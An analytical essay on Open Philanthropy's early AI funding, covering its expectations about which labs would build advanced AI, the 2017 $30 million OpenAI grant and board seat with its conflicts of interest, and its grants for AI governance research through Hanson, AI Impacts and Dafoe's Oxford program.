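Surprising progress in AI can come from a well-known laboratory rather than a secret project. DeepMind was one of the best-known AI laboratories when AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, beat a professional in 8 of 10 games in October 2015. By March 2016, only five months later, an improved version had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 4 games out of 5. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether the result should have surprised anyone, given the investment and hardware behind it.

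In his talk, Dewey contrasted a world in which transformative AI comes "somewhat by surprise", when few people have spent their careers thinking about it, with one in which such people have been working together for years. The surprise he described is a lack of preparation, which a famous company could exploit or cause as easily as an unknown team could. He also pointed out that self-driving cars had taken longer to reach the roads than their technical progress suggested. A long delay between laboratory and market might hide how much AI could already do, then cause a sudden jump when the obstacles were removed.

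Karnofsky feared that early regulation would drive research underground, so he must have thought secret work was possible, at least if rules gave people a reason to hide. But he also expected that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of its benefits and risks and would try to improve the outcome. That is hard to reconcile with a small team building it unnoticed. The best inference is that the staff mostly expected visible builders but never ruled out hidden ones.

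For a funder the difference is practical:

| What a funder could pay for | If a few visible laboratories lead | If a hidden team leads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence | It can advise the laboratory or seek a formal role in it. | It does not know whom to approach. |
| Work on regulation | Governments know whom to inspect and can enforce rules. | Rules have little force, and may give the team more reason to hide. |
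| Watching for warning signs | Papers, products and hiring give some notice. | The team may reveal nothing until it succeeds. |
| Training researchers | Laboratories can hire them. | The training helps if a member of the team has received it. |
| Published safety methods | Laboratories can adopt them, and outsiders can ask whether they have. | The team may adopt them, but nobody can check. |

Vicarious falls between the two columns because anyone in the field could know that it existed and had money, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge its progress.

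Open Philanthropy did not have to choose between these two views of who would build advanced AI for every grant, since it preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios. Training researchers and publishing safety methods have some value under either view. The staff reasoned similarly about OpenAI. They thought it was very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and argued that working closely with the laboratory would help them understand and respond to a wide range of situations.

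That last argument is only partly convincing. The funder would learn a lot about AI research from a working relationship with OpenAI and meet people who might later work elsewhere. But its influence at OpenAI would be much less useful if the leader in AI turned out to be a rival company, a government or an unknown team. A role in one laboratory would help in fewer possible futures than training people would.

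### Companies, governments and China

In the 2017 talk, Dewey said that AI might shift influence between countries or industries, and that anyone who saw this coming might start a conflict early. There might be arms races or development races "between governments or between companies". A developer in a race would have a reason to put less money and time into safety in order to move faster.

Dewey named only OpenAI and DeepMind as possible competitors. They were rivals "in theory" to produce artificial general intelligence, but he was encouraged that their safety teams had published research together, in which an AI system learned from people's ratings of its behaviour. He named no government as a developer. He mentioned the United States government when someone asked about jobs, wondering whether self-driving trucks might provoke it into a strong reaction.

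Another questioner asked whether it would be possible or wise to slow AI down until work on safety and strategy had matured. Dewey guessed that Open Philanthropy had no good way to do this, because the rest of society was putting too much money and pressure behind AI, and that it would take a concerted effort by a much larger community. He also thought that safety researchers needed fairly capable systems to study. His answer suggests that he did not expect restraint by one or two laboratories, even leading ones, to stop the technology.

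The number of possible builders also depends on what the leading developers publish. When OpenAI was founded, it stressed distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy disagreed with how it framed the risks. The staff thought broad distribution might turn out to be a good strategy, but that keeping some major breakthroughs secure might also prove important. By 2017 they saw OpenAI's more recent statements as consistent with this view and knew of no clear remaining disagreement. Dewey told his audience that the grant did not signal strong support for openness. He said openness looks attractive if the main fear is that a small group will take too much influence, but secrecy looks better if one hostile party could do immense harm. He called this a shallow analysis and wanted people to work through particular scenarios in detail.

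Publication also affects the small-team scenario, though Dewey did not make the connection. A group that can read about the leaders' breakthroughs does not have to discover them itself. Openness would therefore shrink the known laboratories' lead and increase the number of groups a funder or regulator might have to worry about.

Karnofsky was more definite about companies in his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris. He said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain had "outsized influence" on whether machine learning researchers regarded safety as a legitimate career. He also thought that if transformative AI seemed imminent, people would quite likely see the leading laboratories as the experts and turn to them for advice. The 2017 page also described the laboratories as having great influence before anyone builds transformative AI.

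He discussed misuse in terms of states. He imagined AI making a leap in science like AlphaGo's in Go, and compared the result to the beginning of the Cold War, when a couple of countries led all others in one branch of science. He wanted people who knew international politics to work out what would happen if AI sharply increased some countries' ability to develop technology before others caught up, and whether agreements made in advance could keep the situation stable.

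Taken together, these comments describe companies leading AI research and states gaining or losing power from it. Karnofsky did not explain how the technology would get from companies to states. A government might buy it, seize it, steal it or build its own. A funder would need to know which, because a company that sells to its own government needs different advice from one that a foreign government is trying to steal from.

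The two 2016 posts, the OpenAI grant page and Dewey's talk do not discuss China as a likely builder of transformative AI, and Karnofsky did not name it when he made the Cold War comparison. The closest reference is to a California laboratory run by Baidu, a Chinese company. *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, the transcript of a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, adds nothing about likely builders, and Karnofsky mentioned the OpenAI grant there only as one the audience probably knew about. Open Philanthropy's staff may well have discussed China in private, and the Cold War comparison may make readers think of rival powers, but these sources do not show that the staff expected a race between the United States and China.

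### Did expected computing costs drive the funding?

Open Philanthropy may have been interested in large laboratories because it foresaw that only a few rich organisations could afford the huge amount of computing power needed to train the best AI systems. But the document people would most naturally cite for this explanation came after that interest began. OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, its analysis of the rapid growth in the computing used for the largest training runs, in May 2018, two years after Karnofsky's posts and 14 months after the OpenAI grant page.

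Open Philanthropy's staff had written about hardware earlier, but for other reasons. In a study of AI timelines last updated in July 2016, Muehlhauser suggested that it was easier to forecast what technology would be able to do than how it would do it. One of his examples was how much computation a given sum of money would buy in 20 years.

Karnofsky drew on that research in May 2016. He called better hardware a key factor in making deep learning practical, and mentioned the hardware investment behind DeepMind's successes with Go and Atari video games. He thought an affordable computer might already match the processing power of a human brain, and that there was a reasonable chance of this happening within 20 years. He gave the comparison little weight, but he would have thought quite differently about the chance of transformative AI arriving soon if such computers had seemed clearly several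 decades away.

These statements are all about when AI might become powerful or what had made recent progress possible, and none includes a claim that the cost of computing would limit the number of builders. Cheaper computing would, on its own, increase that number. The cost of a training run is roughly the amount of computation multiplied by its price. Suppose a run costs $100 million and the price of computation halves every two years. After ten years the same run costs about $3 million, which a small company could raise. But if the amount of computation needed for a leading run doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold over those ten years while the price falls to one thirty-second, so the leading run costs $3.2 billion.

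The figures are invented, but they show why an early interest in hardware did not imply an expectation that costs would rise. Muehlhauser's example and the comparison with the brain were about how much computation money would buy, while *AI and Compute* was about how much the largest projects were using. The argument that a few rich builders would develop advanced AI depends on the largest projects' use of computation growing faster than the amount money can buy. The staff had not published that argument by the time of the OpenAI grant.

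The conditions on the OpenAI grant page are also evidence against the explanation. A laboratory had to have the right aim, do leading research and employ excellent people. None of the conditions concerned how much computing power it owned or could buy. In a 2018 interview, three months before *AI and Compute*, Karnofsky did say that a state-of-the-art laboratory was much more expensive than a group that studied only safety, and that OpenAI relied heavily on large-scale experiments. But he was describing the grant, and did not argue that expense would keep other builders out. He also discussed how much computing power it might take to imitate the brain of a mouse, a monkey or a person, but as a topic for a specialist in AI timelines whom he hoped to hire.

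The staff might still have held the belief privately. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast drew on many conversations that he did not document, and advisers who worked at OpenAI could have told him how fast its computing needs were growing. But the published reasons are enough to explain the grant without this belief. Open Philanthropy thought a few laboratories had unusual talent, ambition and standing among researchers, and that one of them was willing to give it a role in return for funding.

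Computing became much more prominent in Open Philanthropy's later work on AI timelines. In 2020 it asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* summarizes her method and includes a timeline of past and projected milestones in AI computing. Her report came too late to influence the grants of 2016 to 2019. Open Philanthropy recommended the Georgetown grant after *AI and Compute* had appeared, so *AI and Compute* could have influenced that grant, but the timing isn't evidence that it did.

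## Gaining a role in a laboratory: the 2017 OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, one of the two laboratories it thought mattered most. It would pay $10 million a year for three years as general support, so OpenAI could spend the money on any of its work, not only on safety. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name.

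OpenAI first contacted Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the proposal that became this grant. Moskovitz, whose fortune funded the grant, later wrote on an online forum that, as he remembered it, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman was inviting them to join in and would not have minded a refusal. He wrote that Altman had not been selling a seat to close a deal.

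### What the partnership was for

Open Philanthropy thought that funding OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It hoped for more safety research at OpenAI and elsewhere, and expected to meet top researchers and learn which grants were most likely to reduce risk. Open Philanthropy was less worried about the grant's size than it would have been elsewhere, because OpenAI had other large sources of income. It was less comfortable with the share of some other groups' budgets that it provided.

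Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for:

- alignment research, as far as there was promising work to do
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future
- high-quality basic research.

He also hoped to improve OpenAI's links with groups focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. Only the policy analysis clearly counts as governance, and because the money was unrestricted, the grant's terms don't show how much went to that work. The support for basic research is more surprising from a funder worried about AI. Open Philanthropy did not explain it, but a board seat is presumably more useful at a laboratory that stays near the front of the field.

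The earlier disagreement about distributing AI widely seemed to be over by March 2017, but Open Philanthropy thought new ones might arise because the two organisations had started from different assumptions. It counted this in the grant's favour because it expected productive discussion to result.

According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had already had a related argument in private with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei in early 2016, about the right way to build AI. Brockman thought AI's makers needed to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Karnofsky and Amodei doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that the two men did not want the public to know.

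### Approval at a low price

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got its seat cheaply, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI would not have given up a seat just for a sum that hardly mattered to it, so it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval of OpenAI as a safety project.

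Hoffman worried less about people who already followed the subject than about a newcomer deciding a year later where to put resources. That person would see that the funder many effective altruists trusted had backed OpenAI. If other safety groups it funded, such as MIRI, had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems either, the newcomer would take this for a consensus.

Readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that OpenAI had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted, so it was unclear why it needed anyone's approval. Another noted that pledged money was not the same as available cash, and that $30 million might be a significant share of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman replied that a large share would make matters worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing AI risk.

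Later figures support the doubts about the pledge. OpenAI's nonprofit had expenses of $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), so $10 million would have covered about a fifth of that year's spending. Musk, the main early funder, put in $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on his failed lawsuit against OpenAI. He had earlier claimed about $100 million, according to Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023). Open Philanthropy's $30 million was substantial next to either number.

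Hoffman was therefore probably wrong to infer hidden benefits from a trivial price, but his worry about approval does not depend on that inference. Open Philanthropy had written publicly that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us", and it wanted the partnership to make safety work more legitimate. It is hard to give a laboratory's safety researchers more legitimacy without also giving some to the laboratory. It is unknown how many donors or job-seekers this swayed.

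### Whether the money sped up a race

The $30 million may have helped OpenAI advance AI faster, leaving everyone else less time to prepare, if it was a lot of money to the laboratory. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel raised the grant when he asked Karnofsky about giving that does harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, all else being equal, but did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said the grant was a separate question, because much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions, which he thought had brought benefits. He did not specify the precedents or the benefits.

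Moskovitz thought many of the critics assumed that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. He gave "effectively 0%" probability to OpenAI not starting up without it, which is hard to dispute, since OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. Critics on the forum replied that they were asking about speed. After rereading some messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz's best guess was that with less money OpenAI would have raised its next round, and created its for-profit company, somewhat earlier than 2019. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI down.

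His guess is plausible. At the 2018 rate of spending, $30 million would have lasted about seven months (30 ÷ 51 × 12 ≈ 7). Within six months of announcing the for-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft, more than 30 times the grant. Moskovitz is less convincing when he argues that OpenAI should have been able to draw on its founders' pledges if it needed more. Semafor reported that Musk stopped paying after he left the board in February 2018, less than a year into the grant, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year may have been unusually useful then. Without it, OpenAI might have found other money quickly, or it might have had to drop an expensive experiment and had less to show investors.

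The two defences are also hard to reconcile. Karnofsky gave OpenAI credit for being better than the company that might have replaced it, while Moskovitz said that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. If Moskovitz is right, the grant cannot be credited with OpenAI's existence either, and its defenders have to rely on whatever Karnofsky changed as a director.

### Housemates and in-laws

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, its advisers at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky would help oversee OpenAI's safety work, and Amodei and Christiano did safety research there. Open Philanthropy had consulted its technical advisers about the grant.

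Karnofsky had promised disclosure in his post on hits-based giving, and it allowed readers to discount Open Philanthropy's reasoning accordingly. Open Philanthropy also listed the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage, because they would make communication easier. But Karnofsky had also promised that staff would consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. The public explanation does not identify any such colleague who argued against the grant.

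The ties became closer after the grant. Brockman recruited Daniela Amodei to OpenAI the year after she married Karnofsky, according to To Vima, so Karnofsky was now a director of the organisation that employed his wife and brother-in-law, Dario Amodei. In November 2019 Altman wrote to the board about Dario's promotion to vice president of research. A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it.

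No public evidence shows that Karnofsky handled any of this improperly. But a board has to judge complaints about the chief executive, and Karnofsky could hardly have been neutral in a quarrel between his own family and Altman. Daniela Amodei took her job after the 2017 disclosure, so the disclosure could not have covered it.

### Leaving the board

Around the end of 2020, the Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until autumn 2021. He said he left because of a potential conflict of interest, since his wife was helping to start a competitor. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used tax filings and archived web pages to reconstruct the board's membership. He found no announcement or exact date for Karnofsky's departure, but Karnofsky's name disappeared from OpenAI's website between October and November.

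He had thus kept the seat for more than a year after the grant's three years ended, and for most of a year after his wife left for the new company. It is not public whether he stayed out of any board decisions in those months. Fortune (2025) reported that he himself joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

Helen Toner, Karnofsky's former colleague at Open Philanthropy, joined the board on 8 September 2021. Loeber thought the seat looked permanent, so he guessed that Karnofsky had picked her as his successor. A reader replied that the agreement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not appointed her. Karnofsky described the seat to Patel as being "for a few years", which fits the reader's version better.

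Toner was one of the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He soon returned, and she resigned (Hetzner, 2024). If the seat agreement had expired in 2020, the 2017 grant is only loosely connected to these events, so they don't settle whether it helped safety-minded directors act and prevail.

### The grant's own questions

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It does not appear to have published any of them, and its page about the grant still carried no review in November 2025. By contrast, it had published a detailed assessment of its much smaller grant to the Future of Life Institute within two years. It had set these questions for itself:

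- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Did OpenAI still seem to be one of the few leading research groups?
- How closely did the two organisations agree about the main risks?
- When it came to renewal, did OpenAI appear to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or was Open Philanthropy tangibly helping it become one?

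OpenAI's standing is the easiest to judge. By the end of 2020 it had produced the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and KTVU reported in 2026 that it was valued at $852 billion. Open Philanthropy had chosen a laboratory that became very important, which makes any influence Karnofsky had more valuable and any help the grant gave to OpenAI's progress more serious.

The evidence on agreement is unfavourable. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy since before the grant, left OpenAI partly over safety, although To Vima also described long fights about power and credit. In his last weeks there he wrote a memo contrasting "market companies" such as OpenAI, which hoped to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies" that would research AI's dangers. Open Philanthropy had relied on Amodei's judgement, among others', though it did not necessarily share his views.

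There is very little evidence about OpenAI's activities. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. One episode in To Vima's account looks like the policy analysis Karnofsky wanted. In autumn 2017 an ethics and policy adviser suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could coordinate AI companies and later connect them with the United States government. But Amodei had hired the adviser, and the discussion went badly from his point of view. Brockman took from it the idea of selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, and Amodei considered quitting.

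Confidentiality may explain some of the gap. Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally share about the board. Christiano wrote his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) when he became a director himself. In the discussion below it, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which critics say forbade former staff to disparage the company, though he disputes one critic's legal analysis of the agreement. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, expects him to strengthen its oversight of safety.

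Christiano, one of the advisers named in the grant's disclosures, wrote the statement nine years after the grant. He said he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he was joining because he believed OpenAI could still reduce that risk significantly. His view does not settle what Open Philanthropy should have concluded in 2020. Those who sat on the board with Karnofsky are best placed to judge that, and Open Philanthropy has published nothing from them.

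## Funding researchers: from single scholars to Oxford's governance of AI program

Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board partly to argue for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might cause. Few people were doing such analysis in 2017. Open Philanthropy had begun funding some of them in 2016, when it recommended three grants for research on AI scenarios and policy. The grants totaled about $500,000, far less than the $30 million for OpenAI.

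### Small bets in 2016

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, received the first of these grants in June. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked to him in April about why he doubted a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI from modest to overwhelming ability. According to Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016), they discussed how complex the human brain is, how complex systems usually improve, and how much advantage a new invention tends to give its owner.

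The grant paid Hanson to study a future without such a jump for three years. In his proposal, he assumed that human-level AI would come mainly from the steady accumulation of software tools, with costs and values distributed much as they had been in past software. He also assumed that no single actor would dominate the making or use of that software, a "multipolar" outcome. He planned to work out what would happen to society during and after the transition, ideally in a book.

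This is close to the opposite of the small-team scenario, but the grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy expected AI to develop this way. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* states that staff did not necessarily consider Hanson's scenarios the most likely. They wanted the data he would collect, and an example for people who might analyse other scenarios in the same way. They admired his book *The Age of Em*, about a world of brain emulations (working computer copies of human brains), though they did not accept all of it. He had an outline ready before they showed interest, and they believed he would turn to other research without the money.

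George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* allotted $230,059 of the $264,525 grant to pay and benefits, and $7,418 to travel. Open Philanthropy added $12,910 in July 2017, when the university raised its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching, bringing the total to $277,435. The staff planned to ask later how the book was going and whether the work seemed insightful, but their page about the grant still had no answers in 2025.

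The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, received $199,000 in November 2016 for preliminary work on policy questions raised by progress in AI. Peter Eckersley led the work, and Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) cited his background in technology policy and advocacy as the reason for choosing him. Karnofsky had worried that policy grants would prompt premature regulation, and a grant for preliminary questions was less likely to do so than a grant for a campaign.

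The smallest grant, $32,000 in December 2016, went to AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of human-level AI. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) described the money as general support, which the group would use to work on strategic questions about AI risk. Starting small let Open Philanthropy see some of the group's work before committing more. A renewal in 2018 was worth $100,000 over two years, and by 2023 a single grant to AI Impacts had reached $620,000, according to Open Philanthropy's list.

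### Allan Dafoe moves to Oxford

Open Philanthropy gave more support to Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale who studied the global politics of advanced AI. Its first support was two gifts to Yale in July 2017, which totalled $299,320 and are listed in Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. The money covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's salary, health insurance and relocation costs for a year in which he would do part of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

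In 2018 Open Philanthropy followed this with a gift of £323,646 ($429,769.52) to the University of Oxford, where Dafoe was continuing the same research. Together the gifts came to about $729,000, more than two and a half times what Hanson received. Yet Open Philanthropy explained Hanson's grant at length and published only a few sentences about Dafoe's. It didn't say why it chose him or list any doubts, so readers can only infer its reasons.

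The Future of Humanity Institute launched its Governance of AI Program around Dafoe in the last quarter of 2017, a few months after the Yale gifts. He co-directed it with Nick Bostrom. During 2018 the program became the Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe presented the new name as a sign of growth. By then the center had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates in Europe and the United States.

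### The grants to the institute

Open Philanthropy also gave much larger sums to the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole, but not all of that money counts as funding for AI governance.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | George Mason University | $277,435, including the 2017 addition | Hanson's study of multipolar scenarios |
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Preliminary policy work |
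| December 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | General support |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | General support |
| July 2017 | Yale University | $299,320 | Dafoe's research |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | General support |
| 2018 | University of Oxford | $429,770 | Dafoe's research |
| July 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | $12,250,810 committed by January 2021 | AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy" |

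The institute spent about £1 million a year and depended on academic grants that arrived irregularly. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected it to put £1 million of the 2017 grant (£1,620,452) into reserves, so that it could offer jobs without waiting for the next academic award, and to spend the rest on junior staff. AI strategy was only one of the institute's four research themes, alongside technical AI safety, biosecurity, and macrostrategy, which tries to identify the considerations that matter most for humanity's future.

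Beckstead, who investigated the grant, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on such questions. But much of the institute's best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding. Junior researchers received little guidance, and the institute had limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy. A political scientist running his own program would help with both problems. That may be part of why Open Philanthropy paid for Dafoe's move four months later, though it did not say so publicly.

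In July 2018 Open Philanthropy approved a package of up to £13,428,434 over three years, some of it conditional on successful hiring. According to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest pieces would pay for an education and training program, biosecurity researchers and the Governance of AI Program. The 2017 grant had helped fund part of the governance program, according to the same page.

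Governance was probably a minority of the spending, since the package had two other large pieces, but Open Philanthropy never published the split. An even three-way split would have given Dafoe's program about $4 million, several times the gifts made in his name. The gifts to Yale and Oxford are the only amounts that clearly went to his governance research, but Open Philanthropy probably spent more on it.

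### What the research was meant to find out

A funder that wants AI to go well may not know what to pay for. It needs intermediate goals, which are achievements that make a good outcome more likely, such as an agreement between two governments or a bigger lead for a careful laboratory. Research in AI strategy was supposed to identify these goals. This is difficult because nobody may know whether reaching a given goal would do good or harm, a problem called sign uncertainty.

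*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) contains the most thorough list of such questions. Dafoe first drafted this research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme risks, and thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, among others, for especially valuable input.

One of Dafoe's questions was whether a race to build AI is most dangerous when the competitors are close together. Many people assume it is, because a leader with a narrow lead could be overtaken if it paused for safety. If they are right, the leader should arguably stop its methods from spreading. But Dafoe cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If AI followed that model, a donor who helped the leader pull further ahead might make the race worse.

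Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and explained them by comparison with building a new city.

- **The technical landscape** corresponds to the price and strength of steel. Researchers here study which abilities AI could acquire, how quickly, and how much it would cost to make powerful systems safe.
- **AI politics** corresponds to the conflicting motives of developers, residents and businesses. It covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security.
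- **AI ideal governance** corresponds to the master plan. It asks what people would build if they could cooperate, including whose values should count and which institutions could resist capture by a dictator or a majority.

The clusters depend on one another. For example, a technical estimate of the cost of safety can determine which political goal is worth pursuing. Dafoe described a range of opinion on that cost. The most optimistic view is that preventing a catastrophe adds perhaps 1 to 10% to the cost of developing a system, while a middle view puts the increase at 10 to 100%. On the most pessimistic view, safety costs more than the system itself, and the task resembles a moon landing without a single test launch. Ordinary rules and incentives might be enough for competing companies if safety is cheap. But if it is expensive and being first brings large rewards, companies will be tempted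 to skip it, and governments may need far more drastic institutions.

Dafoe concentrated on four sources of catastrophe: totalitarian states that are almost impossible to overthrow because of surveillance and autonomous weapons, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims conflict with human values, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they value to keep up. His definition of transformative AI was looser than Open Philanthropy's, requiring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, but not necessarily on the scale of the industrial revolution. He admitted that the looser definition might distract researchers from the biggest effects, but thought it would help them notice small beginnings, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

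### What Dafoe assumed about companies and governments

Dafoe was more explicit than Open Philanthropy about who might build advanced AI. He opened with a hypothetical in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion and military strategy. The developer in this scenario is a visible laboratory that governments and researchers could advise. He defined the governance problem as preparing for this scenario, along with the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

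He also gave economic reasons to expect few such firms. A better AI service attracts customers, their data improve the service, and the improvement attracts more customers. Developing a service is expensive, while supplying it to one more customer costs little. Talent collects in places like Silicon Valley. He thought that if these trends continued, a few companies might capture most of the value from AI worldwide. Computing power could be part of the high development cost, but he did not single it out. He cited *AI and Compute* elsewhere in the agenda, when discussing how to forecast progress.

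Dafoe took up a question Karnofsky had left open, which was how leadership in AI might pass from companies to states. Countries might first subsidise national champions for economic reasons. If they came to see general AI as a critical military asset, they might take control of research, close it to outsiders and treat it as a matter of national security. Even the belief that AI had military potential could be enough to put governments in the lead and set off a heavily funded race. He offered these as possibilities for research and did not say how likely they were.

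China, which is missing from Open Philanthropy's main public statements of 2016 and 2017, appears throughout the agenda. Dafoe called China a poorly understood and potentially pivotal actor. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily share his view, but by 2018 it was supporting someone who took competition between the United States and China seriously.

He saw mixed prospects for cooperation. Agreements are easier when the parties agree on what compliance means, can check it quickly, lose little if the other side cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. He thought AI compared badly with other fields on all four conditions, but that the prospects might improve if both sides came to fear an unrestricted race. He considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races, although he mentioned the trade war that had just begun.

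He outlined four kinds of international body. The weakest would set safety standards. The next would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, and a stronger one could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would develop dangerous AI under its own control, as American planners after the Second World War had proposed for atomic energy. He called only the weakest almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing.

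### Studying China and asking Americans

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding (2018) did some of the measuring that the agenda called for. He used his own translations of Chinese policy texts, figures on AI development in several countries, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. The study appeared in March 2018, eight months after China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI.

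Ding argued that China's AI effort began before the plan, and that the plan did not prove central control. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and companies, ministries and local governments were pursuing their own interests. He also found that Chinese researchers and companies were starting to discuss AI safety seriously, though some leaders in the field dismissed calls for regulation.

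To compare countries, he built an AI Potential Index from four drivers of progress: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he used proxy measures of a country's share of the world total. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in access to data, which would need more than four times the weight of each of the other drivers for the two countries to score equally.

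Ding called the index a first estimate, limited to measures for which both countries had reliable figures, and said the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) put the ratio in its headline without those caveats. Ding told Axios that some of the talk about China's advances was overblown. His study usefully countered the claim that China was already winning, but a comparison of inputs in 2018 could not show which country would lead when transformative AI arrived.

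Baobao Zhang and Dafoe studied a different influence on policy, American public opinion. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 and matched them to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the population in age, sex, race and education. GovAI registered its plan of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The main findings came out in January 2019:

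| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Developing AI | 41% support, 22% oppose |
| Whether AI and robots need careful management | 82% agree |
| Developing high-level machine intelligence | 31% support, 27% oppose |
| Its effect on humanity | 34% expect harm, including 12% who expect something extremely bad; 26% expect good |
| Chance that it exists by 2028 | 54% in the median answer |

In the survey, high-level machine intelligence meant machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. Support for developing it exceeded opposition by four points, barely more than the sampling error. University researchers and the military were the most trusted developers, each with the confidence of about half the public, and Facebook was the least trusted.

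The survey also included an experiment on attitudes to an arms race with China. Information about the race's risks slightly reduced support for investing more in military AI, while a nationalist message and a warning about the threat to humanity had no effect. These results were only slightly useful to anyone deciding how to talk about AI in public. The authors called them suggestive and said they raised more questions than they answered. Many respondents had probably never considered the subject, so their opinions could easily change.

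The agenda has the clearest connection to Open Philanthropy's funding, since Dafoe was its main author and the gifts covered his salary and assistants while he wrote most of it. Ding thanked Muehlhauser for comments, and also Helen Toner, who spent time in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's program, but his acknowledgements mention no grant. Open Philanthropy's general support may have reached him through the institute, which also had money from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. GovAI credited the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund with a grant for further opinion surveys. Dafoe put the grant at $250,000, but neither he nor Zhang said who had paid for the June 2018 survey.

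A better-known survey, of machine learning researchers' forecasts, was done too early for the Dafoe gifts to have paid for it. AI Impacts posted results in December 2016, and the paper, which Dafoe co-wrote with the group's Katja Grace and others, followed in May 2017. Open Philanthropy's first $32,000 for AI Impacts could at most have helped pay for the writing. Crediting Open Philanthropy with everything that GovAI listed among its achievements would overstate its role.

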